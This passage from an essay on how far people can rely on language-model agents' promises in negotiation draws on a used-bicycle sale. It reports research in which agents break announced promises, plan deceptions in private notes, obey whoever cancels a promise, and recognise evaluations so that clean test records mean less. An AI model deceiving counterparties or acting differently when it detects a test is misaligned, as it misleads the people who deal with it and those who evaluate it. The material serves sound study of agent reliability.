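They also seldom discussed breaking a promise. Another model scored the explanations for 20,428 departures, and about half did not mention the announcement, ranging from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5 mini. The prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model may have considered the announcement without mentioning it. Still, an owner who searched the agent's explanations for words like "lie" or "promise" would miss many of its broken promises.

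### Announcements that models made themselves

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted them. The table shows how often players departed from their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

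| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (a joint project) | 61.9% (someone has to volunteer) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (a joint project) | 96.7% (a shared restaurant bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (the shared lake) | 98.6% (a bar that gets too crowded) |

How reliably each model kept its promises varied widely with the game. (The paper describes a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the two figures come from different models, Claude and Llama.) So a buyer who had seen the seller's model keep its word in one kind of deal would have little idea whether it would do so in another.

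A high or low rate of broken promises is also hard to interpret without knowing what the players stood to gain. In the joint project, the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so nobody gains by doing less than the others. All the Claude players announced the maximum effort and delivered it in every round, but they might have done the same without any announcements. In the restaurant game, the Llama players nearly always announced an expensive dish and ordered a cheap one, which kept the bill down for everyone. The GPT-5.2 players broke their word about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one.

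The private plans show whether a model changed its mind or had never meant what it announced. When GPT-5.2 broke its word in the restaurant game, its plan had nearly always set out the deception in advance. In the game where someone has to volunteer, the plan had done so for only 4.5% of its broken announcements, so most of the changes came after it had heard the other players. The prompts may have encouraged deception, though, because each model had to state separately what it planned to do and what it would say in public, and was later reminded that its final choice was private. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that the rates apply only to the conditions they tested.

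When one Llama player shared a bill with four Claude players, it tended to order cheap dishes if the Claude players announced that they would do so, but they ordered expensive ones anyway. The Llama player averaged 0.02 points a round and the Claude players 2.62. Llama's behaviour was consistent with treating other players' announcements as binding, even though it rarely kept its own in this game. A buyer's agent that treated "I will hold it for you" as binding might turn down another bicycle on Wednesday and find on Friday that the first one was gone.

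### Whether a rational person would do the same

One could object that these results show little about promises, because players in these games earn more by breaking their word. A rational person who cared only about the payoff would often break theirs too in a game played once with no penalties. The prompts in both studies also told the models to maximise their own payout, so a model that ignored its announcement was following its instructions.

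This is a good reason not to call the models dishonest based on the 56.6% figure, but it gives the buyer no reason to trust them. The seller's agent will have the same incentive to break its promise if someone offers $80 on Wednesday, and the seller will probably never deal with the first buyer again. A person in that position might still keep a promise out of conscience or fear of a bad review. The experiments gave the models no comparable reason, and the bicycle agent's four-sentence instructions don't include one either.

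Repeated play gives agents a reason to be honest, and in some games they did become more honest. In one game in *When Agents Lie*, each player has five tokens and can put some into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. By then its players were contributing almost nothing, so they had mostly learned to say truthfully that they would contribute little. Such announcements are useful to a buyer, who would rather hear "I'll sell to whoever pays most" than a false promise. In the restaurant game, however, GPT-5.2 still broke 92% of its announcements in the tenth round.

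A better answer to the objection is that models are also unreliable outside games where a rational player would break its word. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examines agents that negotiate contracts and then carry them out over time. Both sides would gain from sticking to the contract, yet the agents broke contracts when it was convenient. Forbidding violations in the prompt, or giving agents an incentive through repeated dealings, made them more reliable, but they often obtained substantially less value.

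### Who can talk an agent out of a promise

Even an agent with no reason to break a promise may drop it because the wrong person tells it to. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied this in a simulated workplace chat. For example, an assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once an agenda is final, and later someone tries to cancel the booking. Under the study's rule, only Alice, someone she has named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise, so a manager can't do so just by outranking her.

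The researchers created 1,440 episodes and tested six models. The table gives results for three of them, and only the last row shows results with a stated policy.

| Situation | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels, but the model doesn't act | 8% | 31% | 17% |
| A colleague cancels directly, and the model doesn't act | 25% | 89% | 83% |
| Alice cancels directly, but the model acts anyway | 69% | 0% | 0% |
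| Alice cancels, a colleague says to go ahead, and the model acts | 94% | 72% | 8% |
| With a policy: a colleague cancels directly, and the model doesn't act | 17% | 25% | 17% |

The smallest of these models often acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then forgot it. The two larger ones kept track of the conversation but obeyed almost anyone who plainly told them to stop. When given a one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel, they failed to act only as often as they did when nobody had cancelled. For GPT-6.1 Sol, all the remaining failures came from a single task whose request left out the text the model was supposed to post.

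In the bicycle sale, a rival buyer might write, "Don't bother holding it for her, I'll pay $80 tonight." An agent that defers to whoever spoke last will sell. If the first buyer writes on Wednesday that she no longer wants it, an agent that loses track of cancellations may keep turning other people away until Friday, which hurts the seller. The experiment can't be used to estimate the exact rates for a sale, because its speakers were genuine members of the same team and nobody offered the assistant money. The researchers also wrote the promise into the conversation, so the models were again dealing with words they hadn't chosen.

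It is harder to say whether the owner can cancel a promise. When Alice's manager cancelled directly and no policy applied, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise every time. Wei and colleagues did not count this as an error, because without a policy it is unclear whether a manager has that right. The bicycle's instructions also don't specify whether the owner may cancel a hold. A published line such as "Once you promise to hold the bicycle, only the buyer can release you" would settle who has the right. It would also give the buyer far more information about the promise than "be friendly but firm" does, although whether the agent obeyed it would still depend on its weights.

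Keeping a list of promises helps only if the agent also has such a policy. When Wei and colleagues gave five models a ledger for recording whom they owed what, four of them almost entirely stopped acting on promises that the right person had cancelled. But without the policy, the models recorded between 42% and 85% of invalid cancellations as valid, and then followed these mistaken records. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

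### When an agent's word adds information

For the promise to tell the buyer something beyond the instructions, the bicycle must be more likely to be there on Friday when the agent has made the promise than when it hasn't:

P(held | s, promise) > P(held | s, no promise).

A promise that every agent makes on request doesn't meet this condition unless making it changes what the agent does. Suppose half the agents with these instructions would hold the bicycle for the first buyer even if someone else offered more. If all the agents promise to hold it, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the agent will do so stays at 50%. If the agents that would sell make the promise only a third as often as the others, hearing it raises the estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3), or 75%. An agent that admits when it can't do something, as GPT-6.1 Sol usually did, therefore makes its other promises stronger evidence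 of what it will do.

If making the promise does change the agent's conduct, several things have to go right before the buyer benefits. Say there is a 40% chance that no better offer arrives by Friday, and that without a promise the agent would accept any better offer. With the promise, there is a 90% chance that the scaffold brings it into the later conversation, a 70% chance that the model then resists the higher price, and an 80% chance that nobody talks it out of the promise. The chance that the bicycle is still there is

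0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 70%,

compared with 40% without a promise. If the scaffold doesn't carry promises between conversations at all, the figure stays at 40%. A buyer who thinks these two kinds of scaffold are equally likely should estimate 55%.

The seller can supply some of the missing evidence. The tool list and a record of the agent reserving the listing would rule out an empty promise, and the buyer can check both on Monday without waiting until Friday. The check has to cover the reservation's date as well as its existence, and Tang and colleagues' test would not detect a wrong date. It is harder for the seller to show that the model will resist a better offer, because reliability in one game was a poor guide to reliability in another. The most useful record would show the same model holding similar goods while other buyers offered more.

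The agent and the buyer could also put the promise in a written contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) proposes this as a way for an outside authority to know what agents have agreed. Enforcement from outside the model would matter most on Tuesday, when the neighbour offers the owner $80 in cash at the door and the agent is not told.

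## What it can mean to commit a language-model agent

A seller can commit the bicycle agent in several ways, and each gives the buyer something different to rely on. The seller can fix the text of the instructions, limit the possible outcomes with outside code, lock the agent's whole computation, or guarantee the odds of each response. The seller can also leave the agent unconstrained and promise to pay for whatever it does. The last column of the table shows which factors missing from the disclosed text (the random draw, the conversation, the private inputs and the weights) could still change the result.

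| What the seller fixes | In the bicycle sale | What the buyer must check | What can still change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | The four sentences stay as published | That the text is genuine and complete, and that the agent runs on it | All four gaps |
| The possible outcomes | A program rejects any sale under $50 | That every sale passes through the program and the owner can't switch it off | All four, but only within the limits |
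| The whole computation | The seller locks the weights, private inputs and seed before the talks | A proof for each reply | The conversation; the rest is fixed, though the buyer may not see it |
| The odds of each response | The agent accepts $55 in 30% of runs, give or take 5 points | Test results, and that the tested agent is the one in use | The draw, and any conversation unlike the tests |
| The owner's liability | The owner pays the buyer if the agent breaks a promise | That the owner can pay and the buyer can prove the breach | All four, but the owner bears the cost |

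### Fixing the text

The seller could fix the text by depositing the four sentences with the marketplace, which would refuse any edits until the sale was over. The buyer would then know that the owner couldn't replace "friendly but firm" with "ruthless" halfway through. But the buyer would be no better at predicting whether the agent will accept $55, because all four gaps would remain. The main benefit is that if the agent later sells for $40, both sides will have an agreed record of what the owner told it to do.

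### Limits in code

Suppose the model can only propose a sale, and an ordinary program decides whether the proposal takes effect:

> If the price is $50 or more, complete the sale.
> Otherwise, reject it.

If a program separate from the model blocks any sale below $75, no message, private note, retraining or unlucky sample from the model can produce a sale at $40, and the buyer can be sure of this without knowing anything about the model. The guarantee depends on who controls the program. If the marketplace runs it and the owner can't change it during the talks, the limit would give the seller the kind of commitment Schelling described. An instruction in the prompt can't do that, because a buyer may talk the agent out of following it.

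A limit of $50 still leaves the price open between $50 and $75, and each further guarantee in the code would leave the agent less to bargain over. The seller could add a rule that accepts any offer of $65 or more at once, so the buyer would know that $65 is enough. If the program also rejected every offer below $65, it would set the price by itself and the model would have no influence on it.

Code also checks only the terms it is written to measure. The agent could get past a price check by selling for $50 and promising a $20 refund next week, or by including a lock worth $25. To catch this, the program would have to count refunds and extras, which requires either a standard form for the deal or something that can read free text.

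*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares these two approaches in a game where agents have eight turns before play starts to agree to cover particular tiles for each other. In one version, the agreement becomes a formal contract in JSON, a data format that programs can process. In another, the system keeps the whole conversation, and a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, reads it at each turn to decide whether a proposed move falls under the agreement. Agents can then promise anything they can put into words, but enforcement depends on how the judge interprets those words, so a bicycle buyer would need to know about the judge's weights as well as the seller's.

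### Proving the whole computation

The most complete technical commitment would fix every input except the conversation. It could work as follows:

1. Before the talks, the seller publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, the scaffold, the instructions and any private briefing. Changing a file changes its fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one.
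2. The buyer and seller each contribute a number, and the two numbers together determine the random seed.
3. Each reply comes with evidence that the fingerprinted program produced it from those inputs.

An auditor could provide the evidence by rerunning the conversation on a server built for repeatable output. Some processors can also sign a statement of which program they ran, but the buyer then has to trust the manufacturer. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about its hidden inputs. It doesn't require a trusted auditor or chip maker, but producing one for a large model takes far more computation than running the model.

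With w, s, x and u fixed, the agent's action depends only on the conversation, so a = F(h) for some fixed rule F. The seller can no longer retrain the agent, send it a private message or generate ten replies and pick the best. But the buyer still doesn't know F. If the agent refuses $55, the proof shows that it was always going to refuse that message, which does little to help the buyer decide beforehand what to offer. The seller also has good reason to keep F hidden, since a buyer who had it could try out offers on it before negotiating.

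Tool results complicate the second half of the scheme, since the agent may search for recent sales during the talks. The website could sign its results so that the proof covers them. The proof would then establish what the agent read, but not whether a reported sale at $48 really happened. Proofs about the agent also wouldn't stop its owner from selling the bicycle to a neighbour.

### Guaranteeing the odds, and testing them

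A seller who guarantees the odds promises that, in every conversation of a stated kind, the agent's chance of accepting stays close to a published figure:

|P(accept | s, h) − π(h)| ≤ ε.

Here π(h) is the published chance of acceptance after conversation h, and ε is the tolerance. In the earlier example, the seller announced a 30% chance of accepting $55, and the buyer did better to offer $70 unless the true chance was above 40%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the true chance is at most 35%, so the buyer should offer $70, even though nobody knows whether a given offer of $55 would succeed.

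An independent tester with a copy of the agent could check the 30% figure for one message with about 320 trials, enough to estimate it to within 5 points at 95% confidence. Rare lapses take more work. If the agent sells below its floor with probability p each time a buyer presses it, the chance of seeing no lapse in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting p at 1% and the chance at 5% gives

n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

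so 299 clean trials are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the lapse rate is below 1%. If one lapse occurs, the tester needs 473 trials to reach the same conclusion. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials, and 0.01% takes 29,956. For one bicycle, a 1% limit may be plenty. A marketplace with 1,000 such negotiations a day could pass the first test and still make nearly ten forbidden sales daily.

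These calculations assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real sales, but models are getting better at recognizing tests. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its immediate scenario "metagaming", and cautions that such reasoning may not stay visible in the text the model writes. In November 2026, OpenAI released two new models along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card's highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models scored about the same as the old one on most alignment tests, which Mowshowitz considers a step backward because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

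How much this weakens the evidence depends on how many tests the agent recognises. Suppose it recognises a share r of them, never lapses in those, and otherwise lapses at the same rate p as in a real sale. Its lapse rate in tests is then (1 − r) × p, so 299 clean trials show only that p is below 1% / (1 − r). That limit is 2% if the agent recognises half the tests and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, the clean record is no evidence. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stating that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

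OpenAI's findings come from general alignment tests, and an agent may find it harder to recognize a test that involves selling a used bicycle. A marketplace could make its tests even harder to recognize by sending secret shoppers to real listings, as shops use them to check human staff. Even then, the results would cover only the kinds of message the shoppers sent.

### Surrogate goals

The hardest thing to commit an agent to may be reacting equally to two different threats. Consider again the buyer who threatens to file a false complaint unless the agent takes $10 off. Suppose filing it takes $4 worth of the buyer's time and would cost the seller $30 in lost business. The owner gives the agent an extra goal, to prevent people from burning money, and makes it weigh the burning of $4 exactly as heavily as the complaint. The buyer can now threaten to burn $4 instead. If the agent gives in to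 each threat 40% of the time, the averages are as follows.

| Threat | Buyer's gain | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|
| False complaint | 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $4 = $1.60 | 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $30 = $22 |
| Burning $4 | 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $4 = $1.60 | 0.4 × $10 = $4 |

The buyer does just as well and the seller saves $18. The new goal is called a surrogate goal because it replaces the owner's real interests as the target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

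The benefit depends on the two rates being equal. If the agent gave in to the money-burning threat only 20% of the time, the buyer would lose $1.20 on average by making it, and would go back to the false complaint. If the agent gave in 60% of the time, the buyer would gain $4.40 on average, which could attract people who would otherwise have made no threat. A rule of never giving in doesn't require equal rates, but unlike a surrogate goal, it leaves the other side worse off.

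Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalised the idea. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each country's parliament appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it by force. The parliaments don't know how the representatives will play, so they can't calculate which instructions would give the best result on average. But they can forbid the use of armies and send only their leaders to make demands, while telling the representatives to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war.

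| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs the representatives are told to use | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, neither country does worse than in the original game, and both do better if the demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that every player is certain to get at least as much as under the original instructions. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, because a country that disarmed alone would lose the desert.

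The argument assumes that both sides can see the instructions, that the representatives must follow them, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. A language model is not guaranteed to do this. It may respond differently to a clash of leaders and a war because the words are different, even when the payoffs are the same.

### The 2026 experiments

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which Oesterheld, Conitzer and three colleagues published in April 2026, tested whether language models can meet that requirement. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each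 scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario.

Some models were inclined never to give in, which makes the two rates equal without any surrogate goal. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. To make the problem non-trivial, the researchers wrote prompts that produced a wider mix of responses and told models not to give in to pointless threats.

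Their main measure was the squared difference between two rates, averaged over scenarios:

D = average of (p_after − p_before)².

Here p_before is how often the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p_after is how often the modified agent gives in to the surrogate threat. A D of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. If both true rates were 50%, chance alone would produce an average squared difference of 0.025 with 20 answers from each, or a gap of about 16 points. The researchers corrected for this noise, so an estimate of D can come out slightly below zero.

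The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and gave examples of how to recognise the different kinds of threat. A second method used a scaffold to call the model up to three times, each time with a fresh context:

1. The first call decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the second call rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat, so "burn $100" becomes "spend $100 on negative advertisements".
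3. The last call reads only the rewritten message and decides whether to give in.

The last call's input never includes the surrogate threat, so the agent can't dismiss that threat as harmless at that step. If the first two calls made no mistakes, the agent would, by construction, be equally likely to give in to either threat.

In the other main method, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one variant, they recorded the model's own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give those answers to the matching surrogate threats. Another used answers from GPT-4, filtered to match how often GPT-3.5 gave in. Neither variant included text about surrogate goals in the prompt, during training or testing. A third variant kept the explanatory prompt.

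Fine-tuning matched the two rates best, the three-step scaffold was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Training on the model's own answers worked better than training on GPT-4's. With GPT-3.5, only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results under the scaffold because the model refused to translate so many threats.

A surrogate goal should also not change the agent's other behaviour. The researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to test whether an agent given the goal would make an unusual effort to save the money.

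| Method | Match between the two threats | Change in behaviour when money may burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Three-step scaffold | Good | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

The scaffold and fine-tuning also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but had no such effect on GPT-4. The researchers favoured the three-step scaffold overall because it had smaller side effects.

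In these results, an agent whose prompt described a surrogate goal in detail often failed to behave as if it had one, while two fine-tuned agents did behave that way although their prompts never mentioned it. A buyer who read only these prompts would have picked out the wrong agents. The prompt used to decide whether to give in doesn't reveal the scaffold's method either, because by design it can be the same with or without a surrogate goal.

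The models were old by the time the paper appeared. The fine-tuning took place in April 2024, and the other tests used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A current model might follow the simple prompt much better. The scenarios were also easier than a real negotiation, because each allowed only two responses and had a surrogate threat that clearly matched an ordinary one. If the bicycle agent could also answer a threatened complaint by sending evidence to the marketplace, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

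### What the threatener has to believe

A surrogate goal also has to be credible. The bicycle buyer will switch from threatening a complaint to threatening to burn money only if convinced that the new threat will work just as well. The experiments measured how agents responded to threats, but they included no real threatener who had to decide which threat to make.

A low average squared difference (D) may not convince a buyer, who cares about one scenario. A D of 0.001 across 101 scenarios could mean a gap of 3 percentage points in each, or a gap of 32 points in one and none in the rest. In addition, 20 answers give only a rough estimate of the agent's rate in the buyer's scenario.

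The seller can allow for the threatener's doubt by making the surrogate threat cheaper for the threatener. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes an agent that is as likely to yield to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that costs the threatener α times as much. An α slightly above 1 gives the threatener a reason to prefer the surrogate, and a larger α compensates for the risk that the agent won't react as promised.

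Suppose burning $3 is meant to work as well as a complaint that costs $4, so α is 4/3. If each threat has a 40% chance of success, burning money earns the buyer an average of 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $3, or $2.20, compared with $1.60 for the complaint. The buyer would still prefer to burn money if the agent gave in to it at least 35.4% of the time, which is 4.6 points below the assumed 40%. Checking that two rates near 40% are that close would take roughly 870 trials of each threat, over 40 times as many as the experiments ran per scenario.

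The scaffold may reduce the testing needed. If the buyer could verify that the last call reads only translated threats, the trials could focus on whether detection and translation work, without estimating how often the agent yields. But both steps rely on a language model, and a buyer could look for wording that makes them fail.

### Binding the owner

The owner can make a promise worth relying on even if nobody can guarantee what the agent will do. Suppose the agent promises to hold the bicycle until Friday for a buyer who will pay $65, and the owner leaves a deposit with the marketplace that goes to the buyer if the bicycle is gone. Selling to a neighbour for $80 would earn the owner $15 more, so a deposit of more than $15 makes breaking the promise unprofitable if the buyer can always prove the breach. If the buyer could prove it only half the time, the deposit would have to exceed $30.

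This works even if the buyer doesn't know the weights, the private inputs or the seed. But the deposit gives the owner an incentive, which may not affect the agent. The agent could still sell the bicycle by mistake, and the buyer would then get money instead.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* supports this kind of outside enforcement. It found that agents break contracts when it suits them, and it concludes that real institutional incentives will be necessary because otherwise both agents and their owners may profit from breaches. The agents also left out contingencies that they could have put in plain language. A contract for the bicycle, for example, might not cover what happens if the buyer arrives on Saturday. Overall, the agents' contracts created less value than those of a simple rule that makes gradual concessions.

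The law can also hold owners responsible without a deposit. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2024, is a template for national laws from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and this attribution can't be denied solely because the outcome was unexpected. The bicycle's owner therefore couldn't disown the agent's promise to hold the bicycle just by saying that the agent was never supposed to make one. But Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules, and a model law has no force until a country enacts it.

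Courts and tribunals have already decided related cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation. The passenger didn't have to show why the chatbot had made the mistake.

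In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that B2C2's program had made at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange had reversed them, arguing that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known. The majority looked at what the program's writer knew and held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. That program always did the same thing with the same inputs. It is less clear whose knowledge would count when a language model acts in a way that nobody specified in advance.

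Disclosing the instructions could matter in such a dispute, because in common-law countries people generally can't enforce a deal if they knew the other side was mistaken about its terms. A buyer who has read "Do not accept less than $50" and talks the agent down to $40 would struggle to claim that the price looked intentional. Nothing in the instructions contradicts the promise to hold the bicycle, so the buyer would probably have a stronger claim to rely on it.

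Businesses could settle some of these questions in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms with UNCITRAL in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. For two people arguing over a bicycle, going to court would cost more than they could win, so a deposit that the marketplace controls may protect the buyer better than a legal right.

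### When both sides commit

Stronger commitments can also make both sides worse off. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that the demands are incompatible.

The same could happen with the bicycle, which is worth $80 to the buyer and $50 to the seller. Suppose they would split the $30 difference equally without commitments. Each side can instead install code that rejects any deal giving that side less than 60% of the difference, or $18, without seeing whether the other has done the same. The seller's code would reject any price below $68, and the buyer's would reject any price above $62. If only one side does this, the other settles for $12, but if both do, there is no sale.

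Let c be the chance that the other side has installed such code. Installing it earns $18 × (1 − c) on average, and staying flexible earns $15 × (1 − c) + $12 × c. These are equal when c is 20%, so there is an equilibrium in which each side installs the code 20% of the time. The table also shows what happens if the code can be set to accept nothing below 90%.

| Share each side can demand | Chance that each side commits | Chance of no sale | Average gain for each side |
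|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments possible | – | 0% | $15.00 |
| 60% | 20% | 4% | $14.40 |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | $5.40 |

In other equilibria, one side always commits and the other always yields, but the two sides would have to know in advance which of them will yield. In this situation, an agent bound only by its instructions has an advantage over code, because it may yield and save the sale.

DiGiovanni points out that if a side promises to withdraw its demand when the demands clash, an opponent who knows this has an incentive to demand more. Both sides may therefore prefer demands that they can't revoke.

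A safe Pareto improvement could reduce the damage instead. The two sides could agree that if their demands of $68 and $62 clash, the bicycle will sell for $65 and each will give $3 to charity. Each would then gain $12, the same as if they had conceded, so neither profits from provoking a clash with an opponent who has already committed.

However, the agreement also makes tough demands safer. Committing now earns $18 against a flexible opponent and $12 against a committed one, while staying flexible earns $15 and $12 respectively. Both sides may therefore commit every time and gain $12 each, less than the $14.40 they averaged without the agreement. DiGiovanni describes this as a form of moral hazard and expects counterparts to join such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. It is hard to check whether it does when an agent's owner can retrain it in private.

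Faster verification would help avoid a clash, because a buyer who saw the seller's limit of $68 before setting their own would do better to accept it. But the seller would then get $18 for having moved first, so both sides would have reason to commit as early as possible, before learning much about the bicycle or each other.
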